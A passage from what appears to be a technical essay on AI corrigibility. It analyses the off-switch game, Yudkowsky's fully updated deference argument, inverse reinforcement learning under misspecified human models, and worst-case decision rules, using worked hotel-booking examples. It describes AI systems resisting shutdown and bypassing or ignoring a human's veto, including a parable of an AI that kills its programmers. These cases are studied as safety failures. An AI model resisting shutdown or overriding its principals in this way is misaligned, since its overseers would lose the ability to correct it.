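After 20 answers, the assistant treats a rejection as a mistake. Suppose a resort would be worth 10 to Alice if she liked resorts and −10 if she didn't. The assistant prefers to book without asking once it puts the odds that she likes resorts above 3.6 to 1, because it would then want to book even after a "no". Four answers, two yes and two no, are enough to pass that threshold. Alice then loses 10 points on each booking, whereas her rejections had kept the average loss to 5.

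Chance affects how the assistant's beliefs change along the way but has little effect on where they end up. The probability that the assistant leans towards the false conclusion is 87% after 20 answers and about 99% after 100.

The assistant is misled only if Alice approves more than 39% of the resorts she dislikes, about four times the rate it assumes. A smaller error is enough when the assistant already expects her to be lenient. If it assumed that she approves 60% of the resorts she dislikes, a true rate of 70% would mislead it. An agent can therefore most easily misread the answers of people who approve nearly everything.

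Updating alone doesn't reveal the mistake. If Alice liked resorts and approved 75% of them, the chance of ten or fewer approvals in 20 answers would be about 1.4%, so the data fit the most probable hypothesis poorly. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and the other one fits far worse. To detect the mistake, the assistant would need a separate test of its model, like the burn-in that Milli and colleagues proposed.

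A learner can become confident in one of two hypotheses even when they are equally good. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a model that allows a coin to have only a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. If the coin is fair, both possibilities are equally wrong. Yet 55 heads in 100 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin, give odds of about a million to one in favor of 80%. This problem disappears if the model allows every value from 20% to 80%.

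The learner's actions can also affect which false possibility it settles on. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies agents that act while they learn. An agent's actions determine what data it sees, so the closest model depends on how often it has taken each action.

### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection to deference based on uncertainty applies even if the agent interprets humans correctly. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented it in *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on the online reference work Arbital. He argues that an agent that has learned all it can from humans has no further reason to defer to them, and that an agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now.

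In the page's worked example, an AI initially considers three reward functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, equally likely. No single outcome does well on all three. The AI believes that the humans know which one is correct and would pursue it fairly well themselves. It starts to optimise U₁, and its programmers head for the shutdown button. The AI concludes that U₁ is wrong and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of 50% each.

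Arbital's version uses only symbols, so suppose the AI could score 100 on either function by pursuing it alone, but would then score 0 on the other. It would score 50 on both by pursuing a mixture. The humans, left to themselves, would score 60 on whichever function is correct.

| The AI's option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Continue with U₁ | 0 |
| Switch to U₂, or to U₃ | 50 |
| Pursue a mixture of U₂ and U₃ | 50 |
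| Shut down and leave it to the humans | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which is correct, then pursue it | Nearly 100 |

Without the bottom row, the AI shuts down because the humans know what to aim for, even though they are much worse at optimising. This advantage grows with the number of candidate reward functions. If there were a thousand incompatible ones, a guess would score 0.1 on average, and the humans would only have to beat that. With two candidates the result is less certain, and Arbital concedes that a universe filled half with paperclips and half with staples may well score better than anything people would do.

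In the bottom row, the humans lose their advantage because the AI can learn what they know and keep its superior ability. The off-switch game has no such case, because the robot can learn only from the human's answer.

One possible fix is to make the AI believe that it can't find out which function is correct. Arbital argues that this conflicts with the reason for deferring. The AI shuts down because it expects the humans to act differently depending on whether U₂ or U₃ is correct, and if they do, it can learn the answer by watching them. If the AI has doubts that no observation could settle, it will eventually average over them and act as if it had a single fixed reward function, just as an assistant that can learn nothing more about the hotel replaces its range with the average.

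The argument also applies before the AI has finished learning. If people can predict that it will eventually want to run things without interference, a sufficiently intelligent AI can predict this too, and it will protect itself in the meantime. It will also resist attempts to replace its prior with one that would lead it to different conclusions.

On his page, Yudkowsky asks for an AI that can regard its own reasoning as flawed at every level. Such an AI would believe that it will reach the wrong answer even after considering the humans' objections, that the humans will do better, and that when they reach for the shutdown button, this is evidence that it is wrong and they are right. He compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tells you that you will die in whichever city you choose. He knew of no way to build the belief into an agent. This belief resembles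 concern about misspecification, except that the agent must also trust the humans more than itself.

### The dispute over the end point

Scott Alexander reconstructed the argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley, and Alexander published Russell's objections together with Yudkowsky's answers. In Alexander's version, designers have tried to build an AI that serves human preferences, but it has come to want a universe full of paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Its programmers try to shut it down, arguing that it doesn't know the colour and that they would at least get that right. The AI asks them their favourite colour, and when they say red, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

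The AI in this story is uncertain only about details, like the drug-testing agent that Soares and colleagues imagined. Its question about the colour is sincere, but no answer can make it give up the paperclips.

Russell replied that the AI could become certain of something so bad only if its prior gave zero probability to everything except paperclips in a few colours. A sensible designer would start with a broad, weak prior, and an AI that gradually narrows it would act cautiously and ask permission along the way. He also treated staying on to observe as one more proposal in the off-switch game. He saw nothing wrong with observing if it is certain to be harmless, but if it might block a railway line or use scarce resources, the AI has a reason to ask first.

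Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth the effort, which may be before it is certain. Its average estimate at that point may be far from what humans value. This answers the point about observing better than it may seem to. Observing may well be harmless, but the AI's reason for staying on is what it plans to do afterwards.

Both sides accept that uncertainty about objectives matters only while the agent can still learn more about them. A commenter in the forum thread *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepted this but still didn't find fully updated deference a very compelling objection. Russell wrote that an AI with no possibility of gaining further information could maximise the average over its remaining possibilities. The two sides disagree about whether people can trust the AI once it has finished learning.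 Astral Codex Ten describes the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

A defender of uncertainty can say that Arbital's example doesn't count against it. If one of the three reward functions is correct, the AI will find it and serve the humans better than they could serve themselves, so shutting it down would be a mistake. If none of them is correct, the designers chose a bad prior, which is a separate problem. On this view, it is impossible for a rational agent to keep deferring after it has correctly worked out what people want, and probably undesirable too.

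This reply refutes the claim that updating is harmful in itself. But people want to be able to shut an AI down mostly because they doubt that they can write a good prior. Assuming a good prior therefore leaves out the case that matters, as Carey argued about the shutdown button. Greater intelligence won't fix a bad prior either, because the paperclip AI need not have any false beliefs about the world and has made no mistake relative to its prior.

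In the table's example, the AI's calculation omits the possibility that every candidate reward function is wrong, because its prior gives no probability to that case. Suppose the designers think the AI's final reward function is correct with probability q, and that staying on scores 100 if it is correct and −1,000 if it is wrong. They should want the AI to shut down and leave them with 60 unless q is above about 96%. The AI compares 60 with nearly 100, so it stays on whatever q is.

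Russell considered a prior that rules out the true reward function but includes one that would give people 99.9% of what they could have had. He wrote that people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts, and he is surely right. Alexander observed that the AI resists shutdown even if its reward function is only 0.1% off, but such resistance would do little harm. However, Russell's 99.9% refers to the outcome, while designers can only try to make the prior or the model of the human nearly right. Whether a nearly right model yields a nearly right outcome is a technical question.

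Russell also objected to the complaint that learning values only moves the problem up a level. He argued that someone who can't guess the square root of a very long number makes real progress by writing down an algorithm and proving that it works. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than a list of them, but he denied that anyone had such a rule. He added that having one would produce an AI nobody needs to shut down, which is different from an AI that accepts shutdown.

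A more modest case for uncertainty is that agents may take a long time to learn all they can. Research on human decision making might improve quickly enough to give each generation of AI an acceptable model of people for its tasks. Uncertainty would then be a stopgap, and its value would depend on whether that research keeps pace with AI.

### Can behaviour alone reveal preferences?

Too narrow a model of Alice can make the assistant confidently wrong, as when it misread her approvals. It could widen the model by allowing that she might approve any proportion of resorts, whether she likes them or not. But then "she likes resorts and approves half" and "she dislikes them and approves half" fit her answers equally well, and no number of answers will change the odds between them. Asking her is also no longer worthwhile, because in this part of the model her answer has no connection with what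 she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

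If Alice always books quiet hotels, for instance, she may like quiet and choose well, or hate quiet and choose as badly as possible. She may also care about nothing and book out of habit, or value each booking simply because it is the one she makes. Watching her in more situations doesn't show which explanation is right, since all four can be extended to fit whatever she does next.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that this preference doesn't help here. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves behaviour unchanged and adds only a few instructions to the program. The Alice who hates quiet and always chooses badly is therefore about as simple as the one who likes it and chooses well. The Alice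 who cares about nothing is probably simpler than either, because describing her takes little more than a list of what she does.

In the off-switch game, an agent that believed Alice always chose the worse option would never wait for her decision, while one that believed she wanted whatever she chose would always wait. But the second agent would also assume she wanted the results of her careless taps.

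The proof depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones because of how much detail it must contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of human bias would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

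People can judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and their judgments are often similar. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and think an AI needs some too, though not necessarily many. Assuming that Alice is noisily rational is enough on its own to rule out the possibility that she always chooses badly. But this assumption is false in detail, so the next question is how much that matters.

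### How wrong can the model of the human be?

Learning a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate the learner's model of the human has to be. They first proved that, in tasks with a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the learner infer a badly wrong reward function. Such an error is possible for any model and any set of observations, even if the observed actions are the human's most likely ones. The proof constructs this case by altering the human's behaviour at exactly the observed actions, which they considered unlikely in practice.

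Their second result is more hopeful. They assumed that one reward function fits the data best and that the human's behaviour is "log-concave" in the reward. Roughly, this means that if an option becomes less popular as the reward changes in one direction, it can't become more popular again as the reward changes further in that direction. Under these assumptions, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model of the human, so improving that model lowers the upper bound on the reward error.

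They tested this in small grid worlds, where simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction, and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the reward improved as its model of the players became more accurate, and they saw no sign that small modelling errors caused large mistakes.

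These experiments support learning from imperfect people, but only in easy conditions. The learner had to infer a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and already knew everything else about the reward. The experiments therefore could not have revealed the effect of a missing feature, like the lift Alice needs for her bad knee. Hong and colleagues warned that relying on their limit when its assumptions fail could lead to catastrophically bad conclusions without anyone noticing.

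Skalse and Abate studied the question in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) for a learner with unlimited data, which rules out errors caused by too little data. They developed the analysis further in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), where they objected that Hong and colleagues' measure of the distance between reward functions is misleading. By that measure, a very small reward function and its exact opposite are close together, although they rank all courses of action in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's own measure is zero only when two reward functions rank all courses of action identically.

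By this measure, the learner can be wrong about how noisy a noisily rational human is without any harm, since a wrong β only rescales the reward. But any error about how much the human discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, may lead the learner to infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one, however small the error.

Some differences between reward functions never show up in behaviour. Suppose Alice's reward function gave her 950 points for entering a hotel lobby and took away 1,000 when she left one step later. If she values the next step at 95% of the present one, the later loss is worth 950 now, so the lobby makes no difference to her. An observer who assumes 95% therefore can't tell whether her reward function contains these two terms. If her real figure is 94%, the loss is worth only 940, and a reward function with both terms would favour lobbies by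 10 points. Multiplying both terms by a hundred makes that 1,000 points, enough to outweigh what she cares about. The smaller the error about discounting, the larger the terms must be to have this effect, but nothing in her behaviour limits their size.

Skalse and Abate describe what a learner can't rule out, which may not be what happens. A learner that prefers small, simple reward functions would not normally invent thousand-point lobbies. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their results, as long as the true one is still included. Designers would then face the same problem as the assistant with the resorts, since a narrower list is easier to learn from but more likely to leave out the true reward function.

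Newer work looks for conditions between these extremes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person who is slightly mistaken about the objective, so that a nearby reward function explains her behaviour. The learned reward then does about as well in new settings as she would, apart from the error of learning from limited data. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), watching someone in environments that differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes can guarantee that the learned reward carries over to new ones, even if the data don't completely determine that reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the human behaves the same way over time and studies one who is still learning.

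The first of these results limits the damage only if a nearby reward function explains the person's behavior, and Alice's careless approvals don't meet that condition. A small error in the reward can also cause a large error in the outcome. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify slight differences between the learned reward and the true one, so they could guarantee nothing about performance in settings the learner hadn't seen. An agent that has stopped deferring and is more capable than the people it learned from will encounter such settings more often than they did.

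## Does fear of a wrong model make an agent wait or act?

An agent that has learned a slightly wrong reward function will not detect the error from its own calculations. Its designers could give it a decision rule that allows for its model being wrong. Economists have studied such rules for decades, and they say that a decision maker who uses one "fears" that her model is wrong. In this sense, an agent fears a possibility if its decision rule gives that possibility more weight than its own probabilities do.

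In the off-switch game, an agent waits if it fears that it has misjudged what Alice wants, but a confident agent stops asking her if it fears only that she will answer badly.

### How economists model the fear

Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour pays out. No single prior explains this, because it would have to give red and black each a probability below 50% in the second urn.

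Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) give the decision maker a set of priors instead of one. She works out each option's expected value under every prior in the set and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy five conditions must choose this way. One of the conditions is monotonicity: if an option is at least as good as another whatever the facts turn out to be, she doesn't rank it lower.

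If the assistant's set contains the hotel ranges −10 to 90 and −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 40 under the first and 10 under the second, so its value under the rule is 10.

This decision maker is pessimistic about which prior is right, but she never looks outside her set. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, considered someone who has a single approximate model and fears that the data come from a distorted version of it. In the simplest form of this idea, an imaginary opponent picks the distorted model that hurts her most, but has to pay for moving away from her own model. The payment is τ times the relative entropy between the two models, which is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Some calculus gives the value of an option as

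V = −τ ln E[exp(−payoff/τ)],

where E is the average under her own model. A smaller τ makes distortion cheaper for the opponent, so it means more fear.

In the hotel example, the range from −10 to 90 can be reduced to two values, 45 with a probability of 90% and −5 with a probability of 10%. These are the averages of the good and bad cases, so booking at once is still worth 40 on average. With τ at 10, the opponent raises the chance of a bad hotel from 10% to 94%. Booking is worth −2.14 under that distorted model, the opponent's penalty for distorting the model adds 19.58, and V is 17.44. With τ at 100, V is 38.7, close to the ordinary average of 40. As τ approaches zero, V approaches −5, the worst result in the model.

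*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* joins the two ideas and derives the combined rule from axioms. The decision maker has a list of models that she has reasons to believe, which the paper calls structured. She also considers distorted versions of each, which she has no particular reason to believe. She computes V for every model on the list and uses the lowest value. Suppose the assistant's list also contains a model in which Alice has only a 60% chance of liking the hotel. V is 17.44 under the original model and 4.06 under this one, so the assistant values booking at 4.06.

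If τ is infinite, distorted models no longer affect the decision, and the rule becomes Gilboa and Schmeidler's. The paper calls such a decision maker "misspecification neutral" because she follows her models whenever they all rank two options the same way.

With a single model, the penalised rule ranks options exactly as an agent would if it trusted its model completely but replaced each payoff with τ(1 − exp(−payoff/τ)). At τ = 10, a gain of 45 counts as 9.9, and no gain can count for more than 10. A loss of 5 counts as 6.5, and a loss of 30 counts as 191. In a one-off choice, then, an agent that fears its model is wrong behaves like one that trusts its model and dislikes losses intensely. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, trace the link between this kind of robustness and risk aversion to much older work in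 control theory.

### Worst-case rules for AI systems

A search found no work that applies these rules to the off-switch game, so the hotel calculations here don't come from any published paper. Recent papers on assistance games address related problems. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the usual assumption that the human and the robot both know the correct prior. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change from round to round in any sequence fixed before the game begins, and it measures the pair's performance by regret, which is how far they fall short of a benchmark. The possible preferences still come from a finite list that both players have from the start.

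The closest match is the Alignment Forum post *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI*. The post describes an AI that has a set of candidate utility functions, each scaled so that shutting down scores 0, and maximises the lowest expected score in the set. The AI therefore never takes an action that it expects to be worse than shutting down under any candidate. If the set contains a utility function and its exact opposite, the AI may be unable to do anything except shut down.

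The post also shows that this kind of AI can value evidence. In its example, there are two candidates and three possible outcomes. One outcome scores 5 under the first candidate and 0 under the second, another scores 0 and 5, and a compromise scores 3 under both. Without evidence, the AI picks the compromise. If it can wait for a signal that is right 75% of the time, following the signal has an expected score of 3.75 under either candidate, so it prefers to wait.

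To get useful work out of such an AI, the post adds a small weight on one particular goal and treats the shutdown button as evidence that this goal is wrong. Pressing the button makes the AI more conservative but may not stop it. Suppose it has already bulldozed a garden to build a road. One of the candidate goals rewards gardens and now has the lowest score, so the AI's best move is to replant before it shuts down. The post warns that this could be quite dangerous, because people might not trust the AI's repairs.

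One commenter feared that the AI would prevent people from building a successor that lacked one of the AI's mistaken candidate objectives. The reply was that the zero point already includes whatever people would do after a shutdown, so the AI would leave the successor's values no worse off than they would otherwise have been, unless those values were missing from the AI's set of candidates.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a human. The agent keeps its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case value across those models. It then draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do.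 If this estimate exceeds the plan's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent asks the mentor.

For example, suppose three models of the world have probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%. The agent keeps the two most probable, which cover 96%. Suppose its best plan is worth 0.2 in the worse of these, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mentor's estimated value is 0.7. The agent then asks the mentor whenever the margin is below 0.5. If the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, it asks a quarter of the time. A less fearful agent that dropped the 36% model might value its plan at 0.8 and not ask.

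Fear makes this agent ask its mentor because the agent judges its own plan by the worst of its models but judges the mentor by a model drawn at random from its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent of this kind will almost certainly never cause a type of event that has never happened before, even if its designers couldn't have described that event. The proof assumes that the agent's models include the true model of the world.

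### Doubt about preferences, trust in the human

Suppose the assistant is sure that Alice answers correctly but fears that it is wrong about her tastes. For every possible value of U, waiting is at least as good as booking or switching off. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and the one in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* both satisfy monotonicity, which means that an option at least as good in every case is ranked at least as high. Both rules therefore rank waiting at least as high as the alternatives, however large the set of priors and however small τ is.

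Fear of a wrong model also increases the advantage of waiting over booking. An ordinary assistant with the range −10 to 90 gains half a point by waiting. If it also considers the range −40 to 60 and judges each action by its worst case, waiting is worth 18 and booking 10, an advantage of 8. In the two-value version of the hotel example with τ at 10, waiting is worth 22.07 and booking 17.44, an advantage of about 4.6.

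A larger advantage matters when asking takes up Alice's time. A penalty of one point per question was enough to make the ordinary assistant book without asking. Subtracting a fixed penalty from every payoff lowers V by the same amount, so at τ = 10 waiting is still worth 21.07 and the assistant asks. Fear therefore restores some of the protection against a wrong prior that the penalty had removed.

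Waiting may be only as good as switching off. If the set of priors includes one under which Alice certainly dislikes the hotel, both are worth 0 in the worst case. Booking is worth less than 0 in its worst case, so the assistant still has no reason to bypass her.

The result depends on monotonicity, which some intuitive ways of being cautious violate. A designer might, for instance, subtract a quarter of the outcome's variance from its average. Waiting has an average of 40.5 and a variance of 182.25, so it would score −5.06. Uncertainty about the size of the gain would then make the assistant switch itself off, even though waiting can't do worse than 0. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* includes a related rule that penalises variance, but the formula for that rule holds only for options where this problem doesn't arise.

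### Doubt about the human's answers

Now suppose the assistant trusts its range of −10 to 90 but isn't sure how reliable Alice is. Its best estimate is that she errs 0.5% of the time, but it fears the rate could be 2%. Booking at once is worth 40 either way, because it doesn't depend on her answer. Waiting is worth 40.3 at an error rate of 0.5% and 39.68 at 2%. The assistant therefore asks Alice if it uses its best estimate, but books without asking if it plans for the worst case.

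The penalised rule gives the same result if the assistant applies it to the error rate alone. When τ is 10, the imaginary opponent raises the error rate from 0.5% to 23%, and waiting is worth 37.9.

Ordinary doubt about Alice does less damage, because an assistant that maximises expected value uses the average error rate. If it gives a 90% chance to an error rate of 0.5% and a 10% chance to a rate of 2%, the average is 0.65%, and it still asks. The worst-case assistant acts as if the rate were 2% whenever 2% is in the set, however improbable that rate is.

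The assistant has guarded against Alice's mistakes but not against having the wrong range. If the range is right and Alice errs 0.5% of the time, she loses only 0.3 points on average by not being asked. But if the true range is the mirror image, −90 to 10, booking loses her 40 points on average, while waiting would have gained her about 0.3.

Fear of Alice's mistakes pushes an agent towards whatever it would have done alone. A designer who wants to make agents suspicious of human judgement would therefore do less harm if those agents lean towards doing nothing.

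Worst-case reasoning can even make an agent refuse to listen. Good's theorem about free information doesn't cover agents that reason this way. Neth points out that an agent that gives special weight to the worst case also gives special weight to the possibility that evidence will mislead it, so it may prefer no evidence. He adds that designers might have good reasons to build such agents, for example because they lack the information to choose precise probabilities.

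Fear of a wrong model can make the assistant act before it listens. The hotel is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to Alice, so booking is worth 2 on average. The assistant fears that someone has wired her "yes" and "no" buttons the wrong way round. Her answer is correct 90% of the time with the right wiring and 10% of the time with the wrong wiring. After a "yes", booking is worth 8.4 if the wiring is right and −4.4 if it is wrong. After a "no", the two figures are swapped. The worst case is −4.4 after either answer, so the assistant won't book once it has heard her, and it gets 0. Booking before she answers gets it 2, so it has a reason not to listen, even though waiting wouldn't lower the value of booking and it would be allowed to ignore her answer.

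An assistant that could commit in advance to booking whatever she said would neither gain nor lose by listening. The loss comes from reassessing the worst case after each answer.

### Doubt about everything at once

An agent that fears that any part of its model may be wrong has a reason to wait, because it may be wrong about the hotel, and a reason to act, because Alice may answer wrongly. The penalised rule accounts for both, because the opponent can distort any probability in the model.

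In the two-value hotel example with an error rate of 2%, the assistant that maximises expected value books at once, because booking is worth 40 and waiting is worth 39.68. At τ = 10, booking is worth 17.44 and waiting is worth 20.47, so the fearful assistant asks, which reverses Neth's result for this error rate.

This is because gains and losses no longer count equally. Booking without asking avoids the 1.8% chance that Alice wrongly rejects a good hotel, but it leaves a 10% chance of a bad one. Under the penalised rule, a missed gain of 45 counts as 9.9 and a loss of 5 counts as 6.5, so a bad hotel matters much more, relative to a missed good one, than before. Using these figures instead of the payoffs in the earlier formula raises the error threshold from 1.2% to 6.8%.

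The assistant books at once if τ is above about 46, waits if τ is between about 46 and 0.8, and switches itself off if τ is below 0.8. It switches itself off because, at such low values of τ, even a 0.2% chance that Alice approves a bad hotel outweighs any benefit the hotel could offer.

This favorable result depends on switching off always being worth 0 in the off-switch game, so a mistaken "no" can at worst lose a gain. In many real situations, stopping a good action does harm. Suppose that whenever the hotel is good for Alice, it is the last room in town, and if she turns it down by mistake, she spends the night at the railway station, which is worth −30 to her. Suppose also that she errs only 0.5% of the time.

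| Case | Rule | Act at once | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "no" is worth 0, error rate 2% | Expected value | 40 | 39.68 | Act |
| Mistaken "no" is worth 0, error rate 2% | Penalised, τ = 10 | 17.44 | 20.47 | Wait |
| Mistaken "no" is worth −30, error rate 0.5% | Expected value | 40 | 40.16 | Wait |
| Mistaken "no" is worth −30, error rate 0.5% | Penalised, τ = 10 | 17.44 | 16.06 | Act |

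In the lower half of the table, the fearful assistant does not defer where the ordinary assistant would. Alice has only a 0.45% chance of rejecting the last room by mistake, but the fearful assistant counts that loss of 30 as 191, which outweighs the much more common risk of a slightly bad hotel. It books without asking whenever τ is below about 12.6.

A fearful agent favours the option whose worst outcomes are less likely and less severe. In the upper half of the table, the worst outcome is −5 whether the assistant waits or acts, but it is fifty times less likely if the assistant waits. In the lower half, the worst outcome of waiting is less likely than that of acting but six times as bad, so the choice depends on how fearful the assistant is.

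A designer therefore can't tell from the amount of fear alone whether it will make an agent more deferential. The last-room case is worrying because it describes emergencies, when a mistaken veto may be a disaster and an agent has the most reason to think it must avoid one. The agent in Neth's climate example would fit it too, if it expected that wrongly rejecting the orange sky would leave people with runaway warming. Such an agent could be very worried that its plan is wrong and still go ahead, because it is more worried about being stopped when the plan is right.

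These figures also depend on the agent's own estimate of the harm from a mistaken veto. If the agent overestimates that harm, fear of a wrong model inflates the estimate further. Reducing the harm a veto can do, for example by keeping another room on hold, would increase deference here more than adjusting τ.

### Possibilities the agent has ruled out

The penalised rule gives unlikely disasters more weight, but only if the agent assigns them some probability. The opponent can multiply a probability by a large factor and incur a penalty, but a probability of zero stays zero. In the paper, the penalty for raising it above zero is infinite.

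Suppose the assistant's prior for the hotel runs from 10 to 90, but Alice is actually suing the owner and would lose 500 by staying there. Suppose also that the assistant puts her error rate at 2%. For every value of U it considers possible, booking is at least as good as waiting, because waiting adds only the risk that she turns down a hotel she would like. Under any monotone rule, the assistant therefore books the hotel, even though monotonicity protected Alice when the assistant trusted her answers.

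Suppose the assistant instead gives the lawsuit a one-in-a-million chance. At τ = 10, booking at once is then worth about −362 and waiting about −323, so the assistant switches itself off. This small change in the prior prevents it from acting unasked, but it also shows that a fearful agent can become useless because someone included a far-fetched possibility.

Changing the measure of distance wouldn't help as long as the agent kept to the axioms in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. One of them requires the decision maker to be indifferent between two options if they have the same result with probability one under every model on her list. An assistant whose models all rule out the lawsuit is therefore indifferent between "book" and "book unless Alice is suing the owner", and won't give up anything to get the exception. The theorem built on these axioms therefore excludes distorted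 models that give weight to events that every model on the list rules out.

A worst-case rule over a set of priors has the same limit. Designers can move that limit by adding a prior, but they would first have to think of possibilities like the lawsuit.

Carey's faulty robot shows that an agent can also be very uncertain about the wrong thing. It is uncertain about θ, but it expects the risky option to be worth either 2 or 54, and even 2 beats its alternatives. Fear would not make it cautious, because no set of priors over θ and no value of τ can bring the risky option's expected value below 2.

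Fear would help if the robot had some doubt about the formula. Suppose it gave some probability to the correct one, under which the risky option is worth −50 when θ is 1. Before hearing any order, a robot that maximises expected value would choose the safe option only if that probability were above 52%. At τ = 10, the robot would choose the safe option if the probability were above 0.7%. Carey's robot has no doubt about the formula, so fear can't help it in this way.

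### When ordinary doubt is enough

A small amount of ordinary doubt, in the right place, is sometimes enough to make an agent deferential without a special decision rule.

Neth's confident assistant, with the range −10 to 90 and an error rate of 2%, booked without asking for an expected gain of 0.32. Suppose it still maximises expected value, but gives a probability q to the possibility that its prior is the wrong way round and that the true range is −90 to 10. Averaged over the two ranges, booking at once is worth 40 − 80q and waiting is worth 39.68 − 40q. Waiting is better if

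39.68 − 40q > 40 − 80q,

which means q > 0.32/40 = 0.008.

The assistant will therefore wait if it assigns a 0.8% chance to the prior being reversed. It can stay almost fully confident in the original range, and it needs no pessimism beyond what its probabilities imply. Its designers would have wanted it to ask at the same point, so an assistant that shared their doubt would make the choice they wanted.

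As its doubt increases, the assistant tolerates more mistakes from Alice. With q at 5.7%, its error threshold is 6.8%, the same as for the fearful assistant with τ at 10. A designer could use either parameter, but q is easier to argue about than τ, whose right value nobody can look up. People can compare q, the chance of a particular mistake, with how often such mistakes have occurred.

Carey's game works out similarly once the human can give orders. Suppose the robot assigns the correct formula a small probability and believes that she gives the wrong order 0.5% of the time. An order for the safe option then multiplies the odds of the correct formula by about a hundred, because under the faulty formula she would give that order only by mistake. A robot that starts with a probability of just over 0.5% for the correct formula will obey her, even with no fear of a wrong model in its decision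 rule.

Most of the change in the robot's estimate comes from the human's order, not from the robot's initial doubt. A robot that feared only her mistakes would change its estimate less after the same order, because it would be more likely to treat the order as a mistake.

These calculations work because somebody can anticipate the reversed range and the reversed sign. Designers can put these mistakes on the list and give them a probability of 1% without making the agent noticeably less useful, but nobody would have thought to list Alice's lawsuit.

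## Will a cautious agent go on asking as it learns?

An agent that is cautious because its model might be wrong protects Alice only if it chooses to ask her, and only while it stays cautious. It may prefer not to ask, and it may lose its caution as it learns, even if its model is wrong.

### When an agent would rather not know

An agent that plans for the worst case can refuse even free information, as the assistant that feared crossed buttons did. Neth finds that agents can also refuse free information if they give extra weight to bad outcomes or doubt that they will update their beliefs correctly.

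Worst-case planning matters most when the agent doesn't know how reliable the human is. The figures that follow illustrate Neth's argument but are not his. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −5, so acting at once is worth 2.5 on average. The human's answer is right with probability r. An agent that has to follow her answer gets 10 with probability r/2 and −5 with probability (1 − r)/2, so deferring is worth 7.5r − 2.5. An agent that can overrule her hears the answer and then decides. If the agent plans for the worst value of r that it considers possible, its options are worth:

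| What the agent knows about r | Act at once | Defer | Listen, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could be anything | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| It is at least 60% | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| It is at least 80% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In the top row, deferring does worst when the human is always wrong. Listening without obeying is little better. Either answer might be the opposite of the truth, so the agent won't act whichever one it gets, and it ends up with 0 instead of 2.5. It defers only if it knows that r exceeds two thirds.

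Before she answers, the agent is sure that the odds are even. Any answer widens its estimate to the whole range from 0 to 1, which philosophers call dilation. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that someone who represents uncertainty by a set of probabilities can sometimes do better by ignoring even relevant information. An ordinary agent that considered every value of r equally likely would also act here, but it would not object to listening first, since her answer would leave its estimate at 50%.

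A good track record could reassure the agent. If r were two thirds or less, the chance of eight right answers in a row would be under 4%. But the agent has no reason to ask the first question, and it can check a "no" only by going ahead anyway. The worst-case rule also has no test for dropping values of r that fit the record badly. An agent that keeps every value the record hasn't strictly ruled out will still plan for an r of 1% after a thousand right answers.

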